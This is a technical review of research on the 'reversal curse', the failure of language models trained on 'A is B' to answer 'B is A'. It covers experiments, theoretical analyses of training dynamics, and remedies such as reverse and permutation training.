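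Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested the objection by separating the order of the names from the meaning of the relation. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families. For most families the text stated each relationship both ways ("A is the father of B", "B is the son of A"), which let the models learn that father and son are inverses. For the test families it stated only one way. Suppose a model has learned that A is the father of B:

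| Question | Answer | Needs the inverse relation? | Order of names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is the son of A? | B | yes | as in training |
| Who is the father of B? | A | no | reversed |

The models had trouble with the order of the facts, not the meaning of the relations. If meaning were the problem, "Who is the son of A?" should have been harder than "Who is the father of B?", but accuracy on questions like the first exceeded 95% in the best conditions, while accuracy on questions like the second peaked at about 50%. Symmetric relations such as "friend" and "spouse" showed the same gap between the two orders, even though reversing them doesn't change the relation.

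The 50% score is far above the near-zero scores of Berglund and colleagues, perhaps because Zhu and colleagues also trained their models on reversed questions about many other families. Zhu and colleagues used text from only a handful of templates, and they mostly report single training runs. But the difference between their forward and reversed scores is hard to explain by anything except order, since both questions concern the same two people and the same fact.

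### Real celebrities and ordinary pretraining

The best-known evidence for the reversal curse is also the weakest. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDB and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It identified 79% of the parents, but when given a parent and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time. For instance, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him when asked for her son.

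The 79% is measured over about 2,000 parents, but the 33% covers only the 1,573 child–parent pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly. Its score for naming the parent on those pairs is therefore 100% by construction. Choosing pairs because the model succeeds in one direction tends to make the other direction look worse. If the pairs were chosen because GPT-4 could name the child, it might sometimes fail to name the parent.

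The scoring, however, was lenient in the reverse direction. Berglund and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted one correct answer as a success, because the question asked for any child and the model might name a sibling of the expected one.

A bigger problem is that the parents are much less famous than their children. There is far more text about Tom Cruise than about his mother, so the model has had less opportunity to learn from text that starts with her name. A parent's name may also be ambiguous. Jennifer Lawrence's mother shares the name Karen Lawrence with many other women, so "Name a child of Karen Lawrence" has many correct answers. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. To address this, Berglund and colleagues tested Llama models that had no such training, and these were also much better at naming parents than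 children. But the difference in fame remains. Without access to the training data, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from order and how much from the scarcity of text about the parents, and Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative.

The test is easy to repeat on a newer model, but the prompt can easily reveal the answer. *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse*, a comment posted online, recommends celebrities whose surname differs from their parent's, because a shared surname is a clue. The tester should first check that the model can name the parent, then ask for the child in a new conversation that doesn't mention the child. Otherwise the model can find the fact in its context and reverse it.

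Better evidence on pretraining comes from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023). An influence function estimates how much the probability of an output would change if a text were added to the training data, without retraining the model. Grosse and colleagues applied this method to pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. They measured how training texts affected the probability of the last two words in the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington". The most influential texts consistently mentioned the first president before they mentioned Washington.

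They then wrote their own training texts about an invented person, Zorald Pfaff, the first President of the Republic of Astrobia. The prompt gave the office and the model had to supply the name. Texts that put the office first had a strong influence, whatever their exact wording, while those that put the name first had much less. Deleting the office from a name-first text did not change its influence. Such a text made the name slightly more likely in general, but the model apparently learned nothing from it about who Pfaff was.

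The effect extended beyond facts about people to translation. When a prompt asked the model to translate English into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly had the English before the Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages reduced the influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they give in full, the drop is smaller, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone already scores 0.020.

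Influence functions only approximate the effect of small changes around the model's final weights, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to generalise across orders in some more complicated way that the method can't detect. But their results complement the fine-tuning experiments because they concern large models trained on ordinary text. Berglund and colleagues also cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that models they trained from scratch completely failed to reverse facts.

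People also find it harder to recall a memorised sequence, such as the alphabet, backwards than forwards. Berglund and colleagues caution that the connection to language models is unclear, and that they know of no effect in people as stark as the one in their first experiment.

### Where the failure disappears

Berglund and colleagues' test of GPT-3 showed that the failure disappears when the prompt contains the statement to be reversed. Lampinen and colleagues made the task harder by putting the entire training set about invented celebrities into the prompt, so that Gemini had to find the right fact as well as reverse it. Gemini was still correct nearly every time, while the model fine-tuned on the same documents scored close to zero.

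Having the facts in the prompt also worked better than fine-tuning on another of their datasets, made up of comparisons between nonsense words, but the difference was smaller. Having learned that "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the nonsense words may interfere with the model's reasoning over a long prompt.

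They also found a case where fine-tuning alone produced some reversal. They built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the real words with invented ones, and described the categories in 2,200 short articles. After training on statements equivalent to "birds include eagles", the model did better than chance on "eagles are a type of bird". The other facts in the articles probably helped. If the model also learns that eagles have wings, it can use that fact to get from eagles to birds. Real facts are usually connected to many others in this way, whereas Berglund and colleagues' celebrities have one fact each and no connection to anything else. A score of zero on isolated facts may therefore exaggerate how badly models do on well-documented subjects. It is probably more representative of obscure subjects, which texts mention once or twice and usually in the same order.

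### Multiple-choice questions

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found that models can also answer reverse questions when given a list of possible answers. They fine-tuned six chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on the name-first and description-first facts of Berglund and colleagues. They tested the models with open questions and with four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the six models, with the reverse questions in the second and fourth rows. For open questions, the score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's response.

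| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name first | the name | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | the description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | the description | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | the name | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

The models showed the reversal curse on open questions, as expected. But on name-first facts, models that almost never produced the right name could pick it out of four about 70% of the time. Stranger still, on description-first facts, the models usually produced Uriah Hawthorne's name when Lin and colleagues asked an open question about the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", but did no better than guessing when given the same question with four names to choose from, including his. Two models with 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern, so it isn't limited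 to small models.

Lin and colleagues take the success on name-first facts as evidence that models understand that a name and a description are equivalent, but have trouble with backward recall. A simpler explanation is candidate checking. The question gives the film and four names, including Daphne Barrington. The model learned the fact with her name first, so it can get from her name to her film. It can therefore recall what each of the four people is known for and choose the one that matches the question, without having to get from the film to the name.

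This is the same Bayes' rule calculation as in the example of the thousand directors, but the options reduce the forward queries from a thousand to four. Unlike an open question, a multiple-choice question gives the model names to start from. Without writing anything down, the model can recall a description at each name's position in the prompt, in parallel, and compare the results with the question at the end.

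Candidate checking also explains why the models failed on description-first facts, if they start from names by default. A model that learned "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne" can't recall anything from Hawthorne's name, so checking the names doesn't help it find the answer. It evidently has the knowledge to recall the name from the description and look for it among the options, since it answers the open question, but it doesn't use this method.

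To test whether models have this habit, Lin and colleagues told four of them to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. For questions about real celebrities, the fact started with a name between 91% and almost 100% of the time, even though the models could identify all of these people from their descriptions. One model that had learned about Hawthorne wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed "Abyssal Melodies", and then chose Pendleton. By one measure, names in the prompt also affected the answer more than descriptions did in the middle and later layers.

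On name-first facts, writing down a fact raised three of the four models' scores to about 96% or more when the question gave the name. When the question gave the description, all four got worse. Llama 2 13B, for example, fell from 70.3% to 48.9%. The drop makes sense if the models had previously been checking several candidates at once, because a model that starts its one sentence with a name has to choose one of the four candidates before it has recalled what any of them did.

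The habit might come from pretraining data. Lin and colleagues examined about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention a person, and in 76.9% of the valid ones the person's name was the grammatical subject. They couldn't test whether this causes the habit, because that would require training a model on different text. The habit doesn't seem to be specific to people, since models that learned about invented novels did well on multiple-choice questions only if the title had come before the plot.

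### Recognising an answer and recalling it

Recognising the right answer to a reverse question doesn't prove that a model stores a link from the target back to the source. Given four options, the model may have followed the forward link from each one and picked the one that led to the target. The same doubt applies to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which found that recent models have trouble recalling the answers to reverse questions but not recognising them, and concludes that the models know the association in both directions.

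The weaker results on description-first facts also count against the idea that the model learned only that Barrington and the film go together, without any direction. Such a link would be enough to pick her name from a list, but it should have worked just as well for Hawthorne, whose name appeared with his symphony as often as Barrington's did with her film. Lin and colleagues make this argument, and it counts against a general two-way link as much as against mere co-occurrence.

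A better test leaves the candidates out of the prompt, so the model has no names to check, and compares the probabilities it gives each candidate as an answer. Berglund and colleagues did this with random names and found no sign of a reverse link. Lampinen and colleagues did it with three alternatives and got almost no correct answers. In both cases, the model's preference for names it had already learned as answers may have hidden a weak link, so these tests don't prove that there is none. But they don't support the idea that the model has a usable reverse link and only needs a hint. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that even when a different training method makes reverse answers possible, models seem to store the two directions as separate entries.

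## Why training on one order leaves the other unlearned

Consider a language model with a vocabulary of three tokens, Alice, Bob and Carol, which predicts each token only from the one before it. It stores one number, called a logit, for every ordered pair of tokens. The softmax of the three logits for pairs that begin with a given token gives the probabilities of what comes after that token. All nine logits start at zero, so every probability is 0.33.

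Now train this model on the text "Alice Bob". The loss is −log p(Bob|Alice). Its slope with respect to each logit in Alice's row is the current probability of that token, minus 1 if the token is the right answer. This gives 0.33 for Alice, −0.67 for Bob and 0.33 for Carol. A gradient step of size 1 subtracts these slopes from the logits, and the probabilities become:

| Previous token | Alice next | Bob next | Carol next |
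| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Bob | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Carol | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The step raises p(Bob|Alice) from 0.33 to 0.58, and after seven such steps it is above 0.9. The loss doesn't depend on Bob's row, so p(Alice|Bob) stays at 0.33 however long the model trains on this text.

Real models compute their logits from weights that all pairs of tokens share, rather than keeping a separate number for each pair, so an update for one pair can affect the others. The reversal curse depends on how much the update changes the logit for the reverse pair.

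### Sharing the weights

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed a very simple model with shared weights. (This is a different team from the one that trained models on invented families.) Each token has a fixed vector, and the logit for y coming after x is

l(y|x) = xᵀΘy

where Θ is a matrix of trainable weights. The reverse logit, l(x|y) = yᵀΘx, uses the same matrix and the same two vectors. If Θ were symmetric, the two logits would be equal, and learning one order would mean learning the other.

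But training doesn't keep Θ symmetric. A gradient step on "x, then y" adds a multiple of x(y − ȳ)ᵀ to Θ, where ȳ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If the vectors have length 1 and the vocabulary is large, a step of size 1 raises the forward logit by about 1 and the reverse logit by about (x·y)², the square of their dot product. Random vectors of 400 numbers typically have a dot product of about 0.05, so the reverse logit rises by about 0.0025, one four-hundredth of the forward logit's rise. If the vectors are exactly perpendicular, the reverse logit doesn't rise at all, and the model is equivalent to the table for Alice, Bob and Carol.

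Zhu and colleagues' main theorem covers the whole course of training. The training data contain many pairs in both orders and one pair in a single order. L is the average loss on the training data, and L_rev is the loss on the missing reverse of that one pair. At any time t,

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

where ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors are long enough. With ε = 0.01, cutting the training loss to a thousandth of its initial value leaves at least 93% of the reverse loss. In a vocabulary of 800 tokens, a model that starts out guessing gives the right reverse answer a probability of 1 in 800, and by this point the probability can have risen to no more than about 1 in 500.

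The theorem assumes that the token vectors are random and fixed, and it needs them to be impractically long. By the paper's formula, even ten pairs in a vocabulary of 100 tokens would need vectors of more than 10²² numbers to guarantee ε = 0.01 with 90% confidence. The length requirement is probably a weakness of the proof rather than a real condition for the curse, because Zhu and colleagues also found the curse in experiments with vectors of ordinary size. They report that the token vectors ended up nearly perpendicular in those experiments too, even when they had far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens.

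They then proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. The probability of every trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of an untrained reverse answer never exceeds 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because Zhu and colleagues assume that the last token of the prompt can't attend to itself. In the two-token prompt "B ←", the model can therefore attend only to B, and the arrow doesn't affect the prediction. This gives the model one independent row of logits per token, like the table for Alice, Bob and Carol, and if B never came first in a training sentence, its row never changed. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that the curse also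 appears in a one-layer model where the relation does affect the prediction, and that adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data removes it. Jeon and colleagues offer a similar theory for masked diffusion models, whose training does include the reverse prediction.

### Deeper models

None of these proofs covers a model with more than one layer, so Zhu and colleagues tested deeper ones. They trained 24-layer transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order only. The models learned all 340 training sentences almost perfectly, but over ten training runs they averaged no better than a uniform random guess on the 60 missing reversals. The result was the same with 12 or 48 layers, with vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens, with names of two or three tokens, and with token vectors either fixed or trained.

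Zhu and colleagues also gave a trained model a single name and recorded its logit for the matching name. The logit was large in both directions for pairs trained in both orders, but for pairs trained in one order it was large in that direction and close to zero in the other. In this respect, the 24-layer networks were much like the table.

The failure again disappeared when the statement was in the context. The researchers trained similar models on seven-token sequences in which a statement is followed by its reversal, and the models correctly completed new sequences of this form. This is consistent with the theory, because training here teaches the models to copy a name from earlier in the sequence, which works for any name.

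### Chains of facts

The same reasoning predicts that a model will fail to combine facts it learned separately, even when neither is reversed. If a model learns "A → B" and "B → C" from separate sentences, training raises the logit for B in A's row and the logit for C in B's row, but not the logit for C in A's row. Zhu and colleagues prove, under similar assumptions, that their one-layer transformer learns both facts but still gives C a probability of no more than 1/M when asked directly what A leads to.

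They also tested this with the 24-layer design. The training data had 140 triples with the indirect fact and 60 without it. On the 60 missing indirect facts, the models did no better than guessing.

The models could infer the missing fact only when Zhu and colleagues gave all three entities in a triple a common token, as if they shared a surname. The models could then get from A to C by copying the shared token, without combining the two facts. Any reversal test with overlapping names could have the same flaw.

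Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that failures on reversed facts and on chains of facts are two cases of a more general problem. Their title comes from experiments on rats in the 1920s and 1930s. A rat that was neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but if it was hungry the next time, it ran straight to the food. It had learned where the food was before it had any use for that information. Lampinen and colleagues think that neural networks mostly don't learn this way, and that training stores information in a form suited to the task at hand.

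In one test, a model learned many codebooks, each of which assigns an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. The training data included every codebook in full and messages encoded with it, but for some codebooks the messages never used certain symbols. The model could recite the whole codebook, and it could encode the unused symbols when the codebook was in the prompt. Without the codebook in the prompt, it failed on messages made up of those symbols. The test didn't reverse any order, so reading direction can't explain the failure.

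### Learning a general rule

One objection is that people don't learn the reverse of each fact separately. They know that if Alice is Bob's wife, then Bob is Alice's husband, and they apply this rule to couples they have just heard of. A model that has seen thousands of statements in both orders might learn the same rule, and then it would need to see a new fact in only one order.

Zhu and colleagues anticipated this objection, so most pairs in their training sets appear in both orders. In the model with the matrix Θ, the rule would simply be a symmetric Θ, which would fit all the training data and also answer the missing question. Gradient descent doesn't find it because nothing in the loss favors symmetry. Training on Carol and Dave in both orders raises the two logits for Carol and Dave and barely changes those for Alice and Bob. Starting from a symmetric Θ wouldn't help, because training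 on the next fact in a single order would make it asymmetric. In the one-layer transformer, no such rule is possible, because each token has its own row and the arrow makes no difference.

This answers the objection for these two models, but a deep network could in principle represent the rule. Experiments are needed to determine whether it learns the rule, and 140 examples aren't many to learn it from.

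Lampinen and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities and the reversals of 19,800 of them. An eighth of the training sequences had both orders of a fact in one context. The model recalled the trained facts and could reverse a fact given in its context, but it scored close to zero on the 200 reversals left out of training. *RECALL* (2025) reports a score of zero on missing reversals even though the training data included example pairs, and concludes that next-token prediction can't achieve this kind of generalisation.

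Decoder-only models can learn to infer reversed relations through ordinary next-token prediction, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*. They invented 1,000 families of ten people, related as husbands, wives, parents, children and siblings. For half the families, the training data contained all 36 facts about how the members were related. For the other half, it left out the 12 facts stating who someone's father or mother was, so the model had to infer them from facts about sons, daughters and spouses.

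The experiment used 27 models, with three runs at each of nine weight decay settings. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which penalises a model for memorising each fact separately. Every model learned the training data perfectly, but all those with weight decay below 1.0 did badly on the missing facts. At higher settings, some still failed, but others got almost all the missing facts right.

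Kim and colleagues then looked for the rule inside the networks. They took the model's vectors for two people, s and o, and tried to fit a matrix M for each relation so that sᵀMo would be 1 if the relation held between them and 0 if it didn't. This has the same form as Zhu and colleagues' formula, but uses a separate matrix for each relation and vectors learned by the model. In a model that had passed the test, the fitted matrices identified the right person over 95% of the time in the middle layers. In one that had failed, they did little better than the one in three expected from guessing.

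A matrix of this kind makes reversal easy, because sᵀMo and oᵀMᵀs are equal. If M stands for "husband", its transpose Mᵀ should stand for "wife". In the successful model it approximately did, and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave a matrix that worked for "father".

The researchers also trained both kinds of model to name a new husband for a woman, then asked about facts that followed from the change, such as who the new husband's wife was and who her children's father was. Both kinds learned the change. The successful models usually updated the related facts as well, while the others almost never did.

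So a decoder-only model can learn a reversal rule from next-token prediction. But the families make this much easier than it would be for Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, because everyone in a family has the same middle and last name. The training sentence "Emily Scott Wall husband Julian Scott Wall" teaches the model to produce Julian's name when the context contains "Scott Wall". A question about the father of another Scott Wall also contains those words, so the model can copy them and only has to choose between three first names. This is the loophole that let Zhu and colleagues' models infer indirect facts. The question "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" contains no such clue to the name Barrington.

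The connected facts about each family seem more likely than the amount of weight decay to explain why Kim and colleagues' models succeeded where others failed. How much weight decay shrinks the weights at each step also depends on the learning rate. At the settings the two papers report, it shrank the weights of Zhu and colleagues' models by 0.9% per step, compared with 0.03% at the point where Kim and colleagues' models began to succeed, so the amount of weight decay probably doesn't explain the difference.

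Lampinen and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained models on text about a hierarchy of 1,100 categories and tested them on questions with 64 possible answers each. When similar categories had similar properties, the models could guess answers by association, and they did fairly well even on reversals. Performance fell when the researchers chose wrong answers from the same branch of the hierarchy as the correct one, which made association less useful.

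### Two representations of one person

The analyses with fixed vectors explain why an update doesn't affect the reverse prediction, but they reveal little about what a deep network would need in order to learn the rule. A rival account addresses this gap by attributing the reversal curse to the binding problem, a long-standing question in cognitive science about how a brain combines separate pieces of information about the same thing.

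When a model reads Alice's name, its lower layers turn the tokens into a vector that represents her, the input vector. To produce her name, it needs an output vector in the last layer that gives the right tokens a high probability. These two representations of Alice need not be similar. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" connects Alice's input vector to Bob's output vector. Answering the reverse question requires a connection from Bob's input vector to Alice's output vector, and these may be quite different from the vectors that training connected. Proponents of this account call this mismatch inconsistency. They also describe a second problem, entanglement, in which the vectors for different people overlap, so learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about others.

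The researchers tested this with small transformers trained from scratch. Ordinary models got 0.0% of reversals right, whatever their depth, and even when they used the same vectors for reading and writing tokens. The researchers then tried a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a vector instead of a token. The AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed this design in 2022.

Their version has a recognition module, which turns each name into a vector, and a semantic module, which takes the source's vector and the relation and predicts the target's vector. Training pulls the prediction towards the recognition module's vector for the right entity and away from its vectors for other entities. The target's vector comes from the same module that reads the source, so each entity has one representation in both roles.

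This design did learn to reverse relations. The table shows how highly it ranked the correct entity among all the entities, averaged over three runs. A score of 1 would mean the correct entity always came first.

| Recognition layers | Semantic layers | Score on reversals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.864 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.573 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.402 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.230 |

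Deeper versions did worse, which is unusual for neural networks. The researchers attribute this to entanglement, whose effects they expect to accumulate across layers. To test this, they first made the network wider, which gives the vectors more room to stay apart. This helped a little. They then replaced part of the recognition module with a memory layer, a very wide layer in which each input activates only a few units, so different names share almost none. This helped much more, although the two versions had almost the same number of effective parameters (61.1 million for the wide one and 61.4 million for the one with memory). Adding a memory layer to an ordinary transformer did not improve reversal, so separating the names seems to help only once each name has a single representation.

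These results show that changing the form of the prediction can be enough, without any reversed versions of the tested facts. Whether the design could work in a general language model is much less clear. Someone has to specify where the entities are in each sentence, which is easy with artificial data and hard with ordinary text. The memory layer also relies on each name belonging to exactly one entity, and would interfere if a person had two names. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

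The binding account is also less of an alternative to Zhu and colleagues' analysis than it first seems. The model with the matrix Θ meets the binding account's standards, since each token has the same vector in both roles and the vectors barely overlap. It still has the reversal curse, probably because its vectors are fixed. In the JEPA design, training on "Alice's husband is Bob" also changes the vectors for Alice and Bob, and the model uses those same vectors when the question starts from Bob. So a model probably needs consistent representations that also change as it learns. Even that may not be enough, since Zhu and colleagues' deeper models also failed with trainable vectors.

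Models can also answer reverse questions without representing a fact and its reverse consistently. Coda-Forno and colleagues studied models that had learned to answer such questions by filling in hidden names during training. For 20 facts, they compared the network's internal vectors just before it answered the direct and reverse questions, and found them far apart. They also trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish pairs containing a fact and its reverse from pairs of unrelated facts, using the difference between the two vectors in each pair. For the decoder-only model, the classifier did no better than chance.

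This is their evidence that the two directions are separate entries, but the measurement isn't ideal. Just before answering, one vector has to lead to "Bob" and the other to "Alice", so they would differ even if both came from a single fact stored earlier in the network. Coda-Forno and colleagues also point out that a linear classifier would miss a more complicated connection between the two.

### Whether the loss prefers a direction

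With next-token prediction, a model can learn nearly as well from a corpus in which every text runs backwards as from one in which every text runs forwards. Its failure to learn a relation in the order missing from its training data is a separate problem.

Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that a model can learn equally well from text in either direction. The paper's theorem is that reversing a whole corpus leaves the loss the same, apart from a relabelling of the tokens. The theorem assumes that a tokeniser trained on the reversed text would split it in the same places, and that the model's positional encoding can be reversed. The paper reports no experiments.

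The proof doesn't establish what the paper claims. It reverses the causal mask along with the text, so the model still predicts the same tokens from the same contexts and the loss doesn't change. A real model trained on reversed text keeps its mask and has to predict each word from the words that originally followed it, which is a different task and might be harder.

The chain rule of probability implies that a perfect model would have the same total loss whether it predicts text left to right or right to left. Any difference in practice must therefore come from one direction being harder for a real network to represent or learn.

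Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, measured that difference. They trained pairs of identical models on the same text, one forwards and one backwards. For models of 405 million parameters, the final losses were:

| Language | Forward loss | Backward loss | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 2.880 | 2.902 | +0.76% |
| French | 2.788 | 2.862 | +2.65% |

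At this size, the backward models were worse in every language tested, including Turkish, Finnish and Vietnamese. The gap grew with model size. In English, the smallest model, with 5 million parameters, was 0.33% better backwards. The gap also grew with longer context windows, which suggests that it comes from connections between distant words. Older networks without attention showed the gap too, and training the tokeniser on reversed text made no difference.

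Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the gap to some operations being easier to do than to undo. They trained models on pairs of prime numbers followed by their product. A model has to multiply the primes when reading forwards and factorise the product when reading backwards. The total loss was about 22 forwards and 30 backwards, although a perfect model would have a loss of 17.6 in either direction. They suggest that languages have developed to be easy to learn for people, who hear them forwards. This is speculative, and the experiment shows only that such an asymmetry is possible.

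A slightly higher loss does not necessarily make a model much less capable. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained forward and backward GPT-2 models of three sizes on neuroscience papers. The backward models were consistently worse at predicting the text but performed about as well as the forward models on BrainBench, a test of predicting the results of neuroscience experiments.

This advantage of one or two per cent for forward text is too small to explain the near-zero scores of Berglund and colleagues' models on reverse questions. Sahasrabudhe attributes part of the curse to the supposed symmetry of the loss, but a model trained entirely on backward text should also have the curse, in the opposite direction. In the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the film would come before the director, so the model would learn to name her from her film but would be unable to name the film from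 her.

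## Changing the training data

Training in either direction leaves the other unlearned, so an obvious remedy is to train a single model on both directions. This changes only the training text and keeps the decoder-only design and next-token prediction.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every training text twice, once as written and once reversed, in separate examples. The model still predicts from left to right, so on the reversed copy it works from the end of the original text to the beginning. The researchers compare reversed text to a second language, since models can often use knowledge from one language in another.

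### Four ways to reverse a sentence

Golovneva and colleagues tried four kinds of reversal. Applied to "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time.", they give something like this:

| Reversal | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Token | . Time Through Journey A directed rington Bar Daphne |
| Word | . Time Through Journey A directed Barrington Daphne |
| Entity-preserving | . A Journey Through Time directed Daphne Barrington |
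| Random segment | Journey Through Time. / Barrington directed A / Daphne |

The first row is written as if the tokeniser splits "Barrington" into two tokens. Entity-preserving reversal needs a separate entity detector to find the names. Random-segment reversal cuts the text into pieces of random length and puts a special marker between them, shown here as a slash. The cuts change each time the text is used in training, so a name split on one pass will often stay whole on the next.

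Reversed training text has to keep names intact because the reversal curse also applies inside them. Word reversal trains the model to predict "Barrington" after the film's title, and "Daphne" after "Barrington". To answer "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" in normal English, the model must produce "Daphne" first, but it has not been trained to predict "Daphne" directly after the title.

Golovneva and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then asked them to name a person from all six details in the biography. The model trained with word reversal gave the correct last name 99.3% of the time but the correct full name 0.0% of the time. The model trained with entity-preserving reversal gave the correct full name 99.0% of the time but the last name alone only 0.3% of the time, because it had only learned to produce the last name after the first.

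Longer names make the problem worse. In another experiment, small models learned 10,000 pairs of entities whose names were made of code words. The training data included half of the reverse statements, and the other half served as the test set.

| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reversal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
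| Entity-preserving reversal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random segments of up to 3 words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Random segments of up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With two-word names, the model could usually put the words back in order, but this soon broke down as names got longer.

Keeping names intact during reversal helps little when the answer is a description. Golovneva and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 7B on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. Entity-preserving reversal raised accuracy on reverse questions from 0.0% to 89.7% when the answer was a name, but only from 4.0% to 6.0% when it was a description. An entity detector doesn't treat a phrase like "the first person to walk on Mars" as a unit, so the phrase ends up backwards. Using random segments of up to 25 tokens, which are long enough to hold most descriptions, gave 99.0% accuracy for names and 70.0% for descriptions.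 The scoring was somewhat lenient, because an answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the first 64 tokens.

None of the reversals helped when a question about the biographies gave only a birth date, and accuracy stayed near zero. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other details, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together. Entity-preserving reversal still reached 87.8% accuracy when the question gave three of the six details. Training on reversed text therefore helps with questions that resemble the whole text, but the model may still fail to name a person when a user remembers only one fact about them.

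### Reversing a trillion tokens

These tests used small datasets in which every fact mattered. Golovneva and colleagues also pretrained models of 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text. The reverse-trained models processed one trillion tokens in both directions, for a total of two trillion. One fair baseline is a data-matched model trained on the same trillion tokens forwards only, with half the computation. The other is a compute-matched model trained forwards on two trillion distinct tokens, which is twice the data.

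| Training | Parent, given the celebrity | Celebrity, given the parent | Average of nine benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward only, 1 trillion tokens | 2.7% | 3.2% | 47.5 |
| Forward only, 2 trillion tokens | 3.9% | 3.9% | 49.4 |
| Token reversal | 3.8% | 3.9% | 48.1 |
| Entity-preserving and word reversal | 3.8% | 10.4% | 47.6 |
| Random segments | 4.5% | 6.6% | 48.8 |

The two celebrity columns show how often at least one of ten attempts was right. Reversal helped models name the celebrity, but the best model still failed on nine questions out of ten, and with a single attempt it scored 3.6%. That model used entity-preserving reversal on only 5% of the text and word reversal on the rest, because running the detector on everything would have taken too much compute. Its score was still rising when training ended, so a longer run with more names kept intact might do better.

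On the benchmarks, which test abilities such as reading comprehension and common sense, random-segment reversal scored 1.3 points higher than the baseline trained on the same data and 0.6 points lower than the one trained with the same amount of computation. A developer who has run out of text would therefore benefit from reversing it, but one who still has fresh text would do slightly better to use that, at least on ordinary tasks.

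Training on large amounts of reversed text doesn't seem to teach a model to reverse facts in general. Golovneva and colleagues took the model pretrained with entity-preserving and word reversal and finetuned it in the normal way on the invented celebrities. It scored 0.0% on reverse questions that asked for a name. *RECALL* reports the same result for a small transformer trained on invented pairs. The model scored 100 when the training data included a reversed copy of each tested fact, and 0 when it included reversed copies only of other facts.

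### Shuffling phrases

In *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a language model, Vicuna 13B, to divide each sentence into its smallest meaningful phrases, such as "Daphne Barrington", "directed" and "A Journey Through Time". During training, the phrases appear in their original order, in reverse order or in a random order, with equal probability, and each phrase stays intact. Tags mark the reversed and shuffled versions. The chosen version replaces the original sentence, so training takes no more computation than before, apart from dividing up the sentences.

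They finetuned Llama 7B this way on three of Berglund and colleagues' datasets. For celebrities introduced name first, accuracy on reverse questions rose from 0% to 100%. Models that had learned who a real celebrity's father or mother was could name the celebrity from the parent's name about 95% of the time, compared with 2% to 10% after ordinary training. For instructions that gave the answer before the question, accuracy rose from 3% to 87% when the model had to answer the question, but fell from 100% to 90% when the test kept the trained order. With a fixed amount of training, each reversed copy replaces one in the normal order.

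Guo and colleagues argue that dividing sentences by meaning makes the method work, but their comparison supports this only for some answers. In shorter training runs, they also cut sentences into five-word chunks regardless of meaning. For reverse questions with a name as the answer, these chunks did as well as the assistant's phrases (96.67% against 95.33%). The assistant's phrases did much better when the answer was a description (72.12 against 44.04 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the correct text) and on the question-and-answer data (87% against 52%). As with the random segments, a chunk has to be long enough to contain the answer, so five-word chunks work for names, which are short.

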